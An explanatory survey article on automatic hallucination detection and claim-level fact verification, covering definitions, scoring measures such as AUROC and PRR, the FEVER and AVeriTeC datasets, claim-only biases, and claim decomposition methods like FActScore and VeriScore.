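# Surveys of automatic hallucination detection and claim-level fact verification

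## Terms, measures and the main reviews

Hallucination detection is the automatic search for false or unsupported statements in a language model's output. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word, which does not guarantee that the text is true. Claim-level fact verification is a closely related task in which a system splits a text into single statements and compares each one with evidence. The methods have two origins. Journalists wanted software to help check what politicians say, and researchers on text generation kept finding material in automatic summaries and translations that had no basis in the original. The field has since grown large. The updated version of *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) analysed 105 methods from a search that ran to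 July 2025.

### What counts as a hallucination

In an invented example, a user asks a model for a one-sentence summary of this passage: "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. In 1903 she won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics." The model writes, "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, won the physics Nobel in 1911 and also won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry."

That sentence contains three claims. A claim is a single statement that a checker can find true, false or unsupported. *Automated Fact-Checking* (Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga, 2021) uses the older wording "a factual statement that is under investigation". The Warsaw claim is true and matches the passage. The 1911 claim is false and conflicts with the passage. The chemistry claim is true, but nothing in the passage supports it.

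Whether the chemistry claim is an error depends on the standard. Faithfulness is agreement with the source text, and factuality is agreement with what is true in the world, whatever the source contains. The claim is factual but unfaithful. A reader who wanted to learn about Curie won't mind it, but someone summarising a witness statement would mind a great deal if the model added true facts that the witness never mentioned.

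Most reviewers use "hallucination" for both factual errors and content that the source doesn't support. Qi and colleagues apply it to text that is contradicted or unsupported by the source input or external knowledge. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) define it almost identically in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, as content that is factually incorrect or not grounded in the given context. A detector is any automatic method that scores or labels all or part of an output as hallucinated or not.

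An example from Qi and colleagues shows that the two standards can lead to opposite judgments. Their source is a news passage that wrongly gives the title of Taylor Swift's album "1989" as "1988 (Taylor's Version)". They present four possible summaries of the passage.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the source | Mentions the album without its title | Copies the wrong title, "1988" |
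| Departs from the source | Corrects the title to "1989" | Places Swift's boyfriend in the wrong football team, with no basis in the source |

If a passage gives an album's title as "1988" but an encyclopedia gives it as "1989", a detector that compares summaries with the passage will accept "1988" and flag "1989". A detector that looks album titles up in the encyclopedia will do the reverse. Both are working correctly, so a developer cannot judge their results without first deciding which standard applies.

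*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks for hallucination detection differ, classifies a proposition as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to some body of evidence. The evidence may be the source the user supplied, documents that a search retrieved, or knowledge of the world at a particular time. The time matters because a claim about who holds an office can be correct when the model's training data end and wrong by the time somebody reads the answer.

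Fact-checking researchers had already urged similar caution. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because systems often do not assess the evidence itself. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, had observed that automated approaches rarely consider how trustworthy their sources are and usually take Wikipedia or a database as given. A claim can therefore be "supported" and still be false if the source is wrong.

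The general surveys of hallucination classify errors in several ways. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee, Frieske and colleagues, 2023) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that nobody can verify from it. The 1911 claim about Curie is intrinsic and the chemistry claim is extrinsic. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflicts with the user's input, with text the model generated earlier, and with established world knowledge. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from factuality and faithfulness and subdivides each. In Kang and colleagues' summary of that scheme, a factuality error either contradicts a real fact or invents one, while a faithfulness error departs from the instruction, from the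 supplied context or from logic. Errors of logic fit slightly less well with the others, because a checker can spot a contradiction between two steps of the same answer without any outside evidence.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination much more narrowly, as a wrong answer that the model delivers with confidence. If the correct year is not 1911, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1911" is an error but not a hallucination, because the reader can see from the hedge that the answer needs checking. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having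 done so in their own work.

The sample of twenty-four people is small, but the gap between principle and practice is clear. The narrow definition suits short questions with known answers. It suits summaries less well, because the problem there may be a true statement with no basis in the source, so the broad definition remains more useful for comparing reviews.

Many detectors rest on natural language inference, or NLI: the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The evidence serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. With the Curie passage as premise, the Warsaw claim comes out as entailed, the 1911 claim as contradicted and the chemistry claim as neutral. (A strict logician might object to the second verdict, since the passage leaves open a second physics prize in 1911. NLI labels generally follow how a person would ordinarily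 read the two texts.)

As Qi and colleagues describe it, NLI treats hallucination as an entailment problem, in which the evidence must entail the generated sentence or claim. Anything short of entailment counts against the output, so a checker needs a rule for whether "neutral" means wrong or unproven. Detectors that sample several answers to one question also often run NLI between pairs of answers, without using evidence, to check whether they agree in meaning.

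### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a score rather than a verdict, and a higher score means a more suspect answer. Suppose a detector scores six answers from a model. The three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

To use these numbers, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system flags an answer. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the system flags. A threshold of 0.55 flags the answers at 0.9 and 0.6. Both are wrong, so precision is 1, but the system misses the wrong answer at 0.4, so recall is two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags four answers, three of them wrong, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to three quarters. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from 0.80 to 0.86. The lower threshold is therefore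 better by F1, though the right choice may differ between a hospital and a trivia app. Precision also depends on how common errors are.

Because of this, researchers usually prefer measures that need no threshold. Kang and colleagues add that detectors score on different scales, so a fixed cutoff is a poor way to compare them. The most common threshold-free measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of correct answers falsely flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one.

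Three wrong and three correct answers make nine pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 rank above all three correct ones. The wrong answer at 0.4 ranks above the correct answers at 0.3 and 0.2 but below the one at 0.5. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

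Kang and colleagues tested 16 detection methods on answers to trivia questions from LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model. The methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.86.

AUROC measures sorting. A user may care more about what happens after discarding the doubtful answers, and the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) addresses that. It starts from a curve: reject the most suspect answer, then the next, and at each step record the share of the remaining answers that are correct. Kang and colleagues define the ratio as

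PRR = (A_detector − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random),

where each A is the area under such a curve: one for the detector's own ordering, one for random rejection and one for an ideal ordering that rejects every wrong answer first. For the same six answers the curves look like this.

| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's order | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
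| Perfect order | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random order, on average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The dip at the third rejection occurs because the system rejects the correct answer scored 0.5 while keeping the wrong one scored 0.4, the only pair in the wrong order. If we take each area as the average of its row, the area is 0.753 for the detector, 0.808 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a random one. The PRR is therefore (0.753 − 0.5) / (0.808 − 0.5) = 0.253 / 0.308, or about 0.82.

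The two measures can rank detectors differently. In Kang and colleagues' results for trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, a detector that rephrases the question and looks for disagreement among the answers had a higher AUROC than one that checks answers with a Google search (0.799 against 0.779), but the search-based detector had the higher PRR (0.673 against 0.587). Kang and colleagues describe PRR as ranging from 0, for random rejection, to 1, but it can be negative when a detector does worse than chance, and their table includes a value of −0.024. They also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. They treat correct answers as the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Readers comparing AUPRC across papers have to check whether each paper treats correct or incorrect answers as positive.

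Calibration differs from ranking. In the strict sense, a score is calibrated when it matches a frequency, so that about 80% of all answers with an error score of 0.8 are wrong. Dividing the six scores above by ten leaves their order and the AUROC of 0.89 unchanged, but the new scores are far too low as probabilities, averaging about 5% when half the answers are wrong.

Kang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any mapping of raw scores into a standard range, usually 0 to 1. Some of these mappings, such as fitting a logistic regression to answers with known labels, aim to produce real probabilities. Rescaling between the lowest and highest observed scores does not, but the resulting number between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for a probability.

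The unit of scoring also matters. A benchmark may put a single label on the whole Curie summary, label each of its three claims, or require the detector to mark the incorrect words. People disagree about where an error begins and ends. For example, one person may mark only "1911" and another "won the physics Nobel in 1911". Belikova and Rykov tested this on 154 English outputs that several people had marked independently, scoring one person's marks against the majority of the others as if a detector had produced them. The average F1 was 0.288 when only identical boundaries counted and 0.653 when overlapping characters counted. A detector as good as a human annotator could therefore score poorly or respectably depending on the matching rule.

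All of these measures need a reference label, which is a verdict on each output that researchers use to score the detector. The label can come from people, from matching the output against a stored answer, or from another language model. Researchers call the testing of detectors meta-evaluation, and they usually use human labels for it.

### The reviews

Thorne and Vlachos complained in 2018 that the communities studying automated fact-checking were often unaware of one another and used inconsistent terms. In 2026, Kim and colleagues made much the same complaint about work on hallucination. The reviews fall into three families, which partly explains why their terms differ.

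The fact-checking reviews cover claims people make in debates, news and social media, and the early ones predate current chatbots. Guo and colleagues describe a pipeline that picks out claims worth checking, finds evidence, reaches a verdict and justifies it. They also point to narrower reviews, including Kotonya and Toni (2020) on explaining verdicts and Nakov and colleagues (2021) on tools that assist human fact-checkers.

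General surveys of hallucination cover detection alongside causes and remedies. Besides the three above, these include *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang, Manzoor and colleagues, 2024), which covers the subject under the term "factuality", and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), which organises it by whether errors arise in data, training or use.

The specialised reviews cover measurement in more depth. Qi and colleagues focus on evaluation methods, and Belikova and Rykov on benchmarks. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, by Shorinwa, Mei, Lidard and colleagues (2024), covers uncertainty broadly. Kang and colleagues review uncertainty methods for hallucination in question answering and, unusually for a review, run their own comparison of them.

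| Family | Review | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Thorne and Vlachos | 2018 | Inputs, evidence and outputs of automated fact-checking |
| | Kotonya and Toni | 2020 | Explanations for verdicts |
| | Guo and colleagues | 2021 | The whole pipeline, from finding claims to justifying verdicts |
| | Zeng and colleagues | 2021 | Finding claims and validating them, mainly against text |
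| | Nakov and colleagues | 2021 | Assistance for human fact-checkers |
| General hallucination | Ji and colleagues | 2023 | Hallucination across text-generation tasks |
| | Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Factuality of language models |
| | Huang and colleagues | 2025 | Types, causes, detection and mitigation |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Detection, explanation and mitigation |
| | Lamba and colleagues | 2026 | Causes, detection, mitigation and prevention |
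| Specialised | Qi and colleagues | 2024, updated 2025 | Automatic evaluation methods and their datasets, text only |
| | Shorinwa and colleagues | 2024 | Uncertainty quantification in general |
| | Kang and colleagues | 2025 | Uncertainty as a detector in question answering |
| | Belikova and Rykov | 2026 | Benchmarks, and what detector scores on them mean |

Together, these reviews describe four approaches. Evidence checkers test whether the output follows from the user's source or from retrieved documents. Claim-by-claim scoring splits a long answer into single statements and calculates the share that the evidence supports. Uncertainty methods compute a score from the model's word probabilities, its internal activations, or the disagreement among several answers to the same question. Language-model judges are models prompted or trained to decide whether an output is correct or supported.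 The approaches overlap in practice, since an evidence checker can use a judge to compare the output with the evidence. Qi and colleagues use only three groups and treat claim-splitting as a technique within the evidence-based group.

The four approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether only outside evidence can expose a wrong answer that a model gives every time and with high probability. The second is whether a detector that does well on one dataset still does well when the topic, the model or the length of the answers changes. The third is how much of a detector's score reflects accuracy, rather than agreement between models, when a language model supplies the reference labels.

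## Checking claims against evidence: fact-checking research since FEVER

The sentence "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won Wimbledon. A program that judges the sentence only by its wording will give the same answer before and after her win. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* to explain why a checker should consult evidence.

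The fact-checking reviews give further reasons to check claims against evidence. Thorne and Vlachos point out that a program trained on claims alone learns the typical style of false claims, so it can miss the many false claims that sound credible. Guo and colleagues add that language models make this worse, because people sometimes trust machine-written text more than human writing. Showing the evidence also helps readers, who often aren't persuaded by a bare verdict of "false" and can use the evidence to see where the checker went wrong.

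Some early systems relied on the speaker's record. Thorne and Vlachos describe one that improved accuracy by counting how often a person's previous claims had turned out false. But habitual liars sometimes tell the truth, and reputable sources make mistakes. Databases of facts make checking easy when they contain the relevant fact, but often they don't, and Zeng and colleagues consider the existing ones too small for the purpose. Much of the later research therefore uses text as evidence, typically from Wikipedia or the web.

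### One claim through the pipeline

In a presidential debate on 29 September 2020, Donald Trump said of manufacturing, "I brought back 700,000 jobs. Obama and Biden brought back nothing." PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated this false. Guo and colleagues open with this example, and it shows quite well which parts of a fact-check are hard to automate.

The pipeline starts with claim detection. A debate transcript contains far more sentences than anyone can check, so a system has to pick out the ones that matter. ClaimBuster, an early system that covers the whole pipeline, separates claims worth checking from unimportant factual claims and from sentences that make no factual claim. Because importance is subjective, some researchers prefer to ask whether readily available evidence could settle the claim. For "I woke up at 7 am today", there is no such evidence. Zeng and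 colleagues describe a detector designed for high recall, because fact-checkers would rather discard a false alarm than miss a claim.

Before looking for evidence, a system can search a database of past fact-checks. Politicians repeat themselves, and *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) mentions one false claim that Trump made more than 80 times. Reusing an old verdict needs some care, because a claim about infection rates that is wrong today may be right next week.

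If there is no match, the system retrieves evidence, usually by finding relevant documents and then selecting sentences from them. The basic methods rank documents by the words they share with the claim, and give rare words more weight. These methods could easily miss the employment statistics needed to check the jobs claim, because a table of statistics is unlikely to contain the words "brought back".

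The verdict often comes from an NLI model that compares the claim with the evidence. PolitiFact found that manufacturing had gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama if the count starts with the recovery from the Great Recession. These figures contradict both halves of the claim, but the Obama figure depends on the starting date, which PolitiFact had to choose and defend. An NLI model can detect that 916,000 is not "nothing", but it can't determine when the count should start.

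The last stage of the pipeline is justifying the verdict, and a good justification would have to mention that choice of date. Guo and colleagues consider a list of the retrieved evidence a weak justification because it leaves out the reasoning and any assumptions. Systems can also highlight the words that most influenced the verdict, show the logical rules they applied, or generate a summary. A convincing summary may still misrepresent how the system reached its verdict, so that needs a separate test.

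### FEVER

Research on this pipeline needed training data, and the datasets available before 2018 either were small or lacked machine-readable evidence. *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) supplied 185,445 labeled claims and, for most of them, the sentences that support or refute the claim.

The claims in FEVER are artificial. Annotators received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims about the page's subject, each containing one piece of information. They could also draw on the opening sentences of linked pages, which made some claims harder to check. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing a detail with a similar or dissimilar one, or making them more general or more specific. Some changes left the claim true, and others made it false or impossible to check.

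In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For Supported and Refuted claims they also recorded the evidence. Under the strict instructions, "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. When five people labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

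A system earns credit for a Supported or Refuted claim only if it gives the right label and returns a complete set of evidence sentences. For example, one claim in the dataset is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Verifying this requires one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, about the county's population. A system that answers "Supported" but finds only one of these sentences gets no credit. NotEnoughInfo claims require only the correct label.

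The first baseline retrieved five pages by word overlap, selected five sentences from them and passed these to an entailment model. It scored 31.87% on the test set, or 50.91% without the evidence requirement. The lower score is below the 33.3% that a program would get by labelling every claim NotEnoughInfo, since a third of the test claims have that label.

Retrieval was the baseline's main weakness. Given the correct sentences, the same entailment model labelled 80.82% of the development claims correctly. But the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for only 55.30% of the claims that needed any, and the five selected sentences for only 44.22%. The scoring was also a little unfair to the baseline. In 21.85% of the 961 errors that Thorne and colleagues examined, the system had retrieved new evidence that the annotators hadn't recorded. The annotators had found only 72% of the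 evidence that experts found with no time limit.

### Guessing from the claim alone

In trials for FEVER, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the designers changed the interface to discourage this. But the wording of the claims still helped predict their labels. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to label FEVER claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%, and was only about 8 points behind NSMN, the leading system that used evidence.

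This was mostly due to the wording of the claims. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were labelled Refuted, as were 90% of those containing "yet to". BERT's original training data also included Wikipedia, so some of its accuracy might have come from facts learned there. Schuster and colleagues tested this with a simpler classifier, first using word representations that carry some knowledge of the world and then random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, which suggests that such knowledge contributed little.

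They then built a test set in which a claim's wording alone doesn't help predict the verdict. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they invented a second pair and matched both claims with both pieces of evidence. This gives four combinations, as in this example about the actor Tim Roth.

| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
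| Claim: Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence will be right half the time. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the ordinary Supported and Refuted claims to 58.7% on the new ones, and that of a BERT model that saw the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Some of the drop may occur because the invented evidence is false. A model that has learned that Roth is English may misjudge a claim when the evidence says he is American. This would still be a weakness, because a fact-checking model should judge claims by the evidence it is given.

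Evidence can still improve accuracy on FEVER. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model scored 61.50% from the claims alone and 88.93% with the evidence. Evidence was more useful on FEVER than on two datasets of real political claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, where the same kind of model did better without the accompanying text. FEVER's full score also offers some protection against guessing, since a system that only guesses labels returns no evidence and gets no credit for Supported or Refuted claims. But a system could still retrieve the right sentences with one component and guess the label from the claim with another.

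Researchers also tried to reduce the bias during training. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes a method that trains a claim-only model together with the main model and uses its predictions to make the main model less likely to learn the same shortcuts. This raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points, to about 66%, which is still modest given that random guessing would score 50%.

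### When nothing contradicts the claim

FEVER's false claims are mostly corrupted versions of Wikipedia sentences, so something in Wikipedia usually contradicts them. Real misinformation often has no source that directly contradicts it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim circulated that half a million sharks could be killed to make the vaccine. No reliable source had written that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had any reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

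In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined how common such cases are. They took 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, and excluded 25 that were unsuitable for text-based checking, such as claims about manipulated images. They then classified how the journalists had refuted the other 75.

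| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| Evidence against the claimant's reasoning or source material | 35 |
| Showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Noting that no trustworthy evidence supports it | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

Only 20 claims, or 27%, suit a system that searches for contradicting text. In 49 cases the journalists had to know what the claimant had relied on, and a search based on the wording of the claim won't reveal that. For example, an article about squalene looks irrelevant to the vaccine claim until someone works out that the claim depends on squalene.

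Sometimes the contradicting evidence exists only because a fact-checker has already published it. MultiFC pairs real claims with Google search results, and Glockner and colleagues found signs of such leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims. A BERT model they trained on the dataset's PolitiFact claims and evidence had an F1 score of 59.3 on claims with leaked evidence and 25.9 on the rest. A good score on MultiFC therefore partly reflects the ability to find a fact-checker's existing answer, which helps with old rumours but not with new ones.

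The 27% figure is a rough estimate, because it comes from only 75 claims on two American sites and some of them could have gone in more than one row of the table. But whatever the exact proportion, a system that needs contradicting evidence is weakest just after a false claim appears, when a correction would do the most good.

### What fact-checkers wanted

Professional fact-checkers also had doubts about automated verdicts. Nakov and colleagues describe interviews by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, with people from 24 organisations. Most did not expect such verdicts to be used in the foreseeable future, and some thought no machine would ever supply the necessary intuition and creativity. Many claims are partly true, or true but misleading without context. Thorne and Vlachos had made a similar point with the claim that the UK would "take back control" of £350 million a week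 by leaving the EU. Fact-checkers had to restate that claim more precisely before they could check it.

Reputation also mattered, because fact-checking organisations depend on their readers' trust and a few wrong verdicts could do them serious damage. If an organisation published the verdicts of a tool that is right 95% of the time, one in twenty would be wrong.

The fact-checkers did want help with the earlier stages: spotting claims, recognising repeats, and finding evidence in long documents, recordings and sources in other languages. Full Fact's own system provided this kind of help, and by 2021 it was in daily use in the UK and several African countries. Nakov and colleagues therefore see professional fact-checkers as the main users, with software providing suggestions and a person deciding.

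The interviews date from 2020, and the technology has changed a great deal since then. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) announced a competition that includes generating complete fact-checking articles automatically. But the worry about reputation has more to do with newsrooms than with technology, and better models won't remove it unless their errors become very rare.

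### AVeriTeC: real claims and web evidence

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC* to fix the main faults of the earlier datasets. It contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the web written as questions and answers. One annotator reads the fact-checker's article about the claim, turns its reasoning into questions, answers them from web pages that predate the claim, and gives a verdict. Another annotator gives a verdict after seeing only the claim, the questions and the answers. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the work, and if their verdicts also differ, the claim is dropped.

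AVeriTeC adds a fourth label to FEVER's three, for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. This label covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context, which partly addresses the fact-checkers' complaint.

The dataset only partly resolves the problem Glockner and colleagues raised. Google's publication dates are sometimes wrong, and about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already checked the claim. For claims like the one about sharks, the dataset records who made the claim, so a system can at least look for that person's reasons. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also split the data by date, so that a model trained before the test period could not have seen the answers. The test claims end in December 2021, so the split no longer ensures this for current models.

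As in FEVER, a verdict counts only if the evidence is good enough, but on the open web two systems can find the same fact on different pages. The scoring program therefore pairs the system's questions and answers with the reference ones so as to make the total word-based similarity as high as possible:

evidence score = (sum of similarities over the best pairing) / (number of reference question-answer pairs).

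If the best matches for two reference pairs have similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, the evidence score is their average, 0.3. This is above the recommended threshold of 0.25, so the verdict would count. The measure is crude. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had people annotate 100 claims a second time, the two sets of human questions and answers scored 0.22 against each other on average, which is below the threshold. Often both annotators had good evidence but had taken it from different sources or phrased it differently.

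The baseline system gave a correct verdict with adequate evidence for 15% of the test claims. Its accuracy was 49% when it was given the annotators' evidence. Retrieval was again a large part of the problem, and so was choosing which questions to search with. In a sample of 20 claims, the baseline's searches found useful evidence for 9. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that searching with the annotators' questions would have raised this to 16.

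The dataset became the basis of a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 edition drew 21 submissions, 18 of which beat the baseline, and that the winner scored 63%. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports seven submissions the next year and a winning score of 33.17%.

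The lower scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the rules had changed. Teams now had to use openly available models on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim. The organisers also used new test claims and a new way of scoring evidence. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a language model now breaks the evidence into facts and measures how well the system's evidence matches the reference evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives both the old and the new score for five systems.

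| System | Old score | New score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.33 | 54 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 | 29 |
| yellow flash | 0.16 | 0.25 | 32 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 | 19 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 | 7 |

AIC CTU came first of these five under the new score and EFC last, but the old score would have put EFC first and AIC CTU fourth. The choice of evidence measure can evidently decide who wins, and scores from different years are a poor measure of progress.

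In 2026 the organisers moved on to claims that combine text and images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report that six entries reached the final test and all beat the baseline, with a top score of 0.5455. Because the task is different, this score can't be compared with the earlier ones either.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) contains a cleaner test of what evidence adds. It reports label accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, with no evidence threshold. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 53.2% without evidence. InFact, which uses the same model with web pages collected by the organisers, scored 72.4%. The 19-point difference is large, but InFact differs from plain GPT-4o in more than its access to evidence. Journalists tend to pick false claims to investigate, and 61% of the development claims are labelled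 Refuted, so a program that always answered "Refuted" would beat GPT-4o without evidence and come within about 11 points of InFact.

Even these figures may overstate the systems' performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) argues that FEVER, AVeriTeC and similar benchmarks all supply clean and complete evidence, so they don't measure how a system performs when the evidence is poor.

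### When a language model makes the claim

Most of this research assumed that a person had made the claim and that a journalist might want to check it. A language model's answer may contain dozens of claims, most of them of no public interest, and any of them could be wrong. Choosing the important ones therefore matters less than splitting the text into claims and checking them all. Speed matters more, because a minute per claim is very fast for a newsroom, but a chatbot answer with 20 claims would take 20 minutes if the system checked them one after another.

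Faithfulness checking, which compares a model's output with the document it worked from, is easier than other fact-checking because the checker already has the source, such as the report that a model has summarised. Glockner and colleagues' difficult cases were difficult because nobody knew at the outset what the claimant had relied on. Glockner and colleagues also observe that once the claimant's source is certain, a checker doesn't need to find a contradiction, because it is enough that the source fails to support the claim. Qi and colleagues describe the same rule for hallucination detectors that use entailment.

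Answers from a model's memory don't have this advantage, but their errors may often be easier to refute than political rumours. A wrong date for Marie Curie's Nobel Prize resembles a FEVER claim in which an annotator has swapped one fact for another, and any encyclopedia will contradict it. So although FEVER's artificial claims are a weakness for studying misinformation, they may match this kind of error reasonably well. The match is poorer for obscure subjects, where there may be no evidence either way. There is also no reason to expect a model's mistakes to contain FEVER's give-away phrases, which came from its annotators' habits.

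Evidence from a language model needs checking too. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos asked ChatGPT to verify AVeriTeC claims without a search engine. It correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens "supported", but as evidence it cited a statement that the US Department of Agriculture never made. A score based only on labels would count this answer as correct. FEVER's rule that the evidence must also be right was meant for systems that retrieve sentences from Wikipedia, but it is at least as useful for systems that can invent evidence.

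The users also differ. The fact-checkers Full Fact interviewed wanted to see the evidence and decide for themselves. A chatbot user may see only a warning beside a sentence, or an answer the system has already corrected. No editor is there to catch a bad verdict, so this use depends most on verdict prediction, the stage of the pipeline that the fact-checkers trusted least.

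## Scoring a text claim by claim

A chatbot's answer may contain 15 correct claims and five wrong ones. If a checker gives the whole answer one verdict, "false" treats it the same as an answer that gets everything wrong, and "true" hides the five errors. Judging each sentence separately only partly solves this problem. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

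Min and colleagues split an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and report the percentage that a chosen source supports. They don't use a "partly supported" label for sentences that mix supported and unsupported information because they think it is too subjective for annotators to apply consistently. In one of their illustrations, two biographies both score zero under an all-or-nothing rule, although the source supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10% in the other.

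Researchers call this splitting claim decomposition, and two later systems changed the method. Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, to cover subjects beyond biographies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed *VERISCORE* to score answers that mix facts with advice, opinions and figures of speech. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VERISCORE, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

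### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie and a model writes: "She was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891, where she shone like a beacon."

The first step is to split the text into claims. FActScore does this by prompting a language model with worked examples, and the result might be "She was born in Warsaw", "She was born in 1867", "She moved to Paris", "She moved to Paris in 1891" and "She shone like a beacon". SAFE reuses FActScore's prompt and adds only a brief task description. VeriScore allows larger claims. Its prompt specifies a single event or state together with the modifiers that identify it, so the place and year of birth would probably stay in one claim.

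The claims then have to make sense alone, since a search engine can't tell whom "she" refers to. FActScore leaves pronouns as they are, and Song and colleagues found it extracting "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This does little harm when the checker is given the subject of the biography, but it would make a web search useless. SAFE has a separate step in which a model rewrites vague references. VeriScore resolves them during extraction by giving the model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, plus the user's question if there was one.

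Some claims, such as "Curie shone like a beacon", can't be verified, so a system needs some way to filter them. FActScore extracts them along with everything else. SAFE prompts a model to discard claims that aren't worth checking, though Song and colleagues found that this step also discards some verifiable ones. VeriScore tries never to extract unverifiable claims, and its results are about what one would hope for. Song and colleagues found that it extracted 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence from model-written stories, against 2.08 from biographies.

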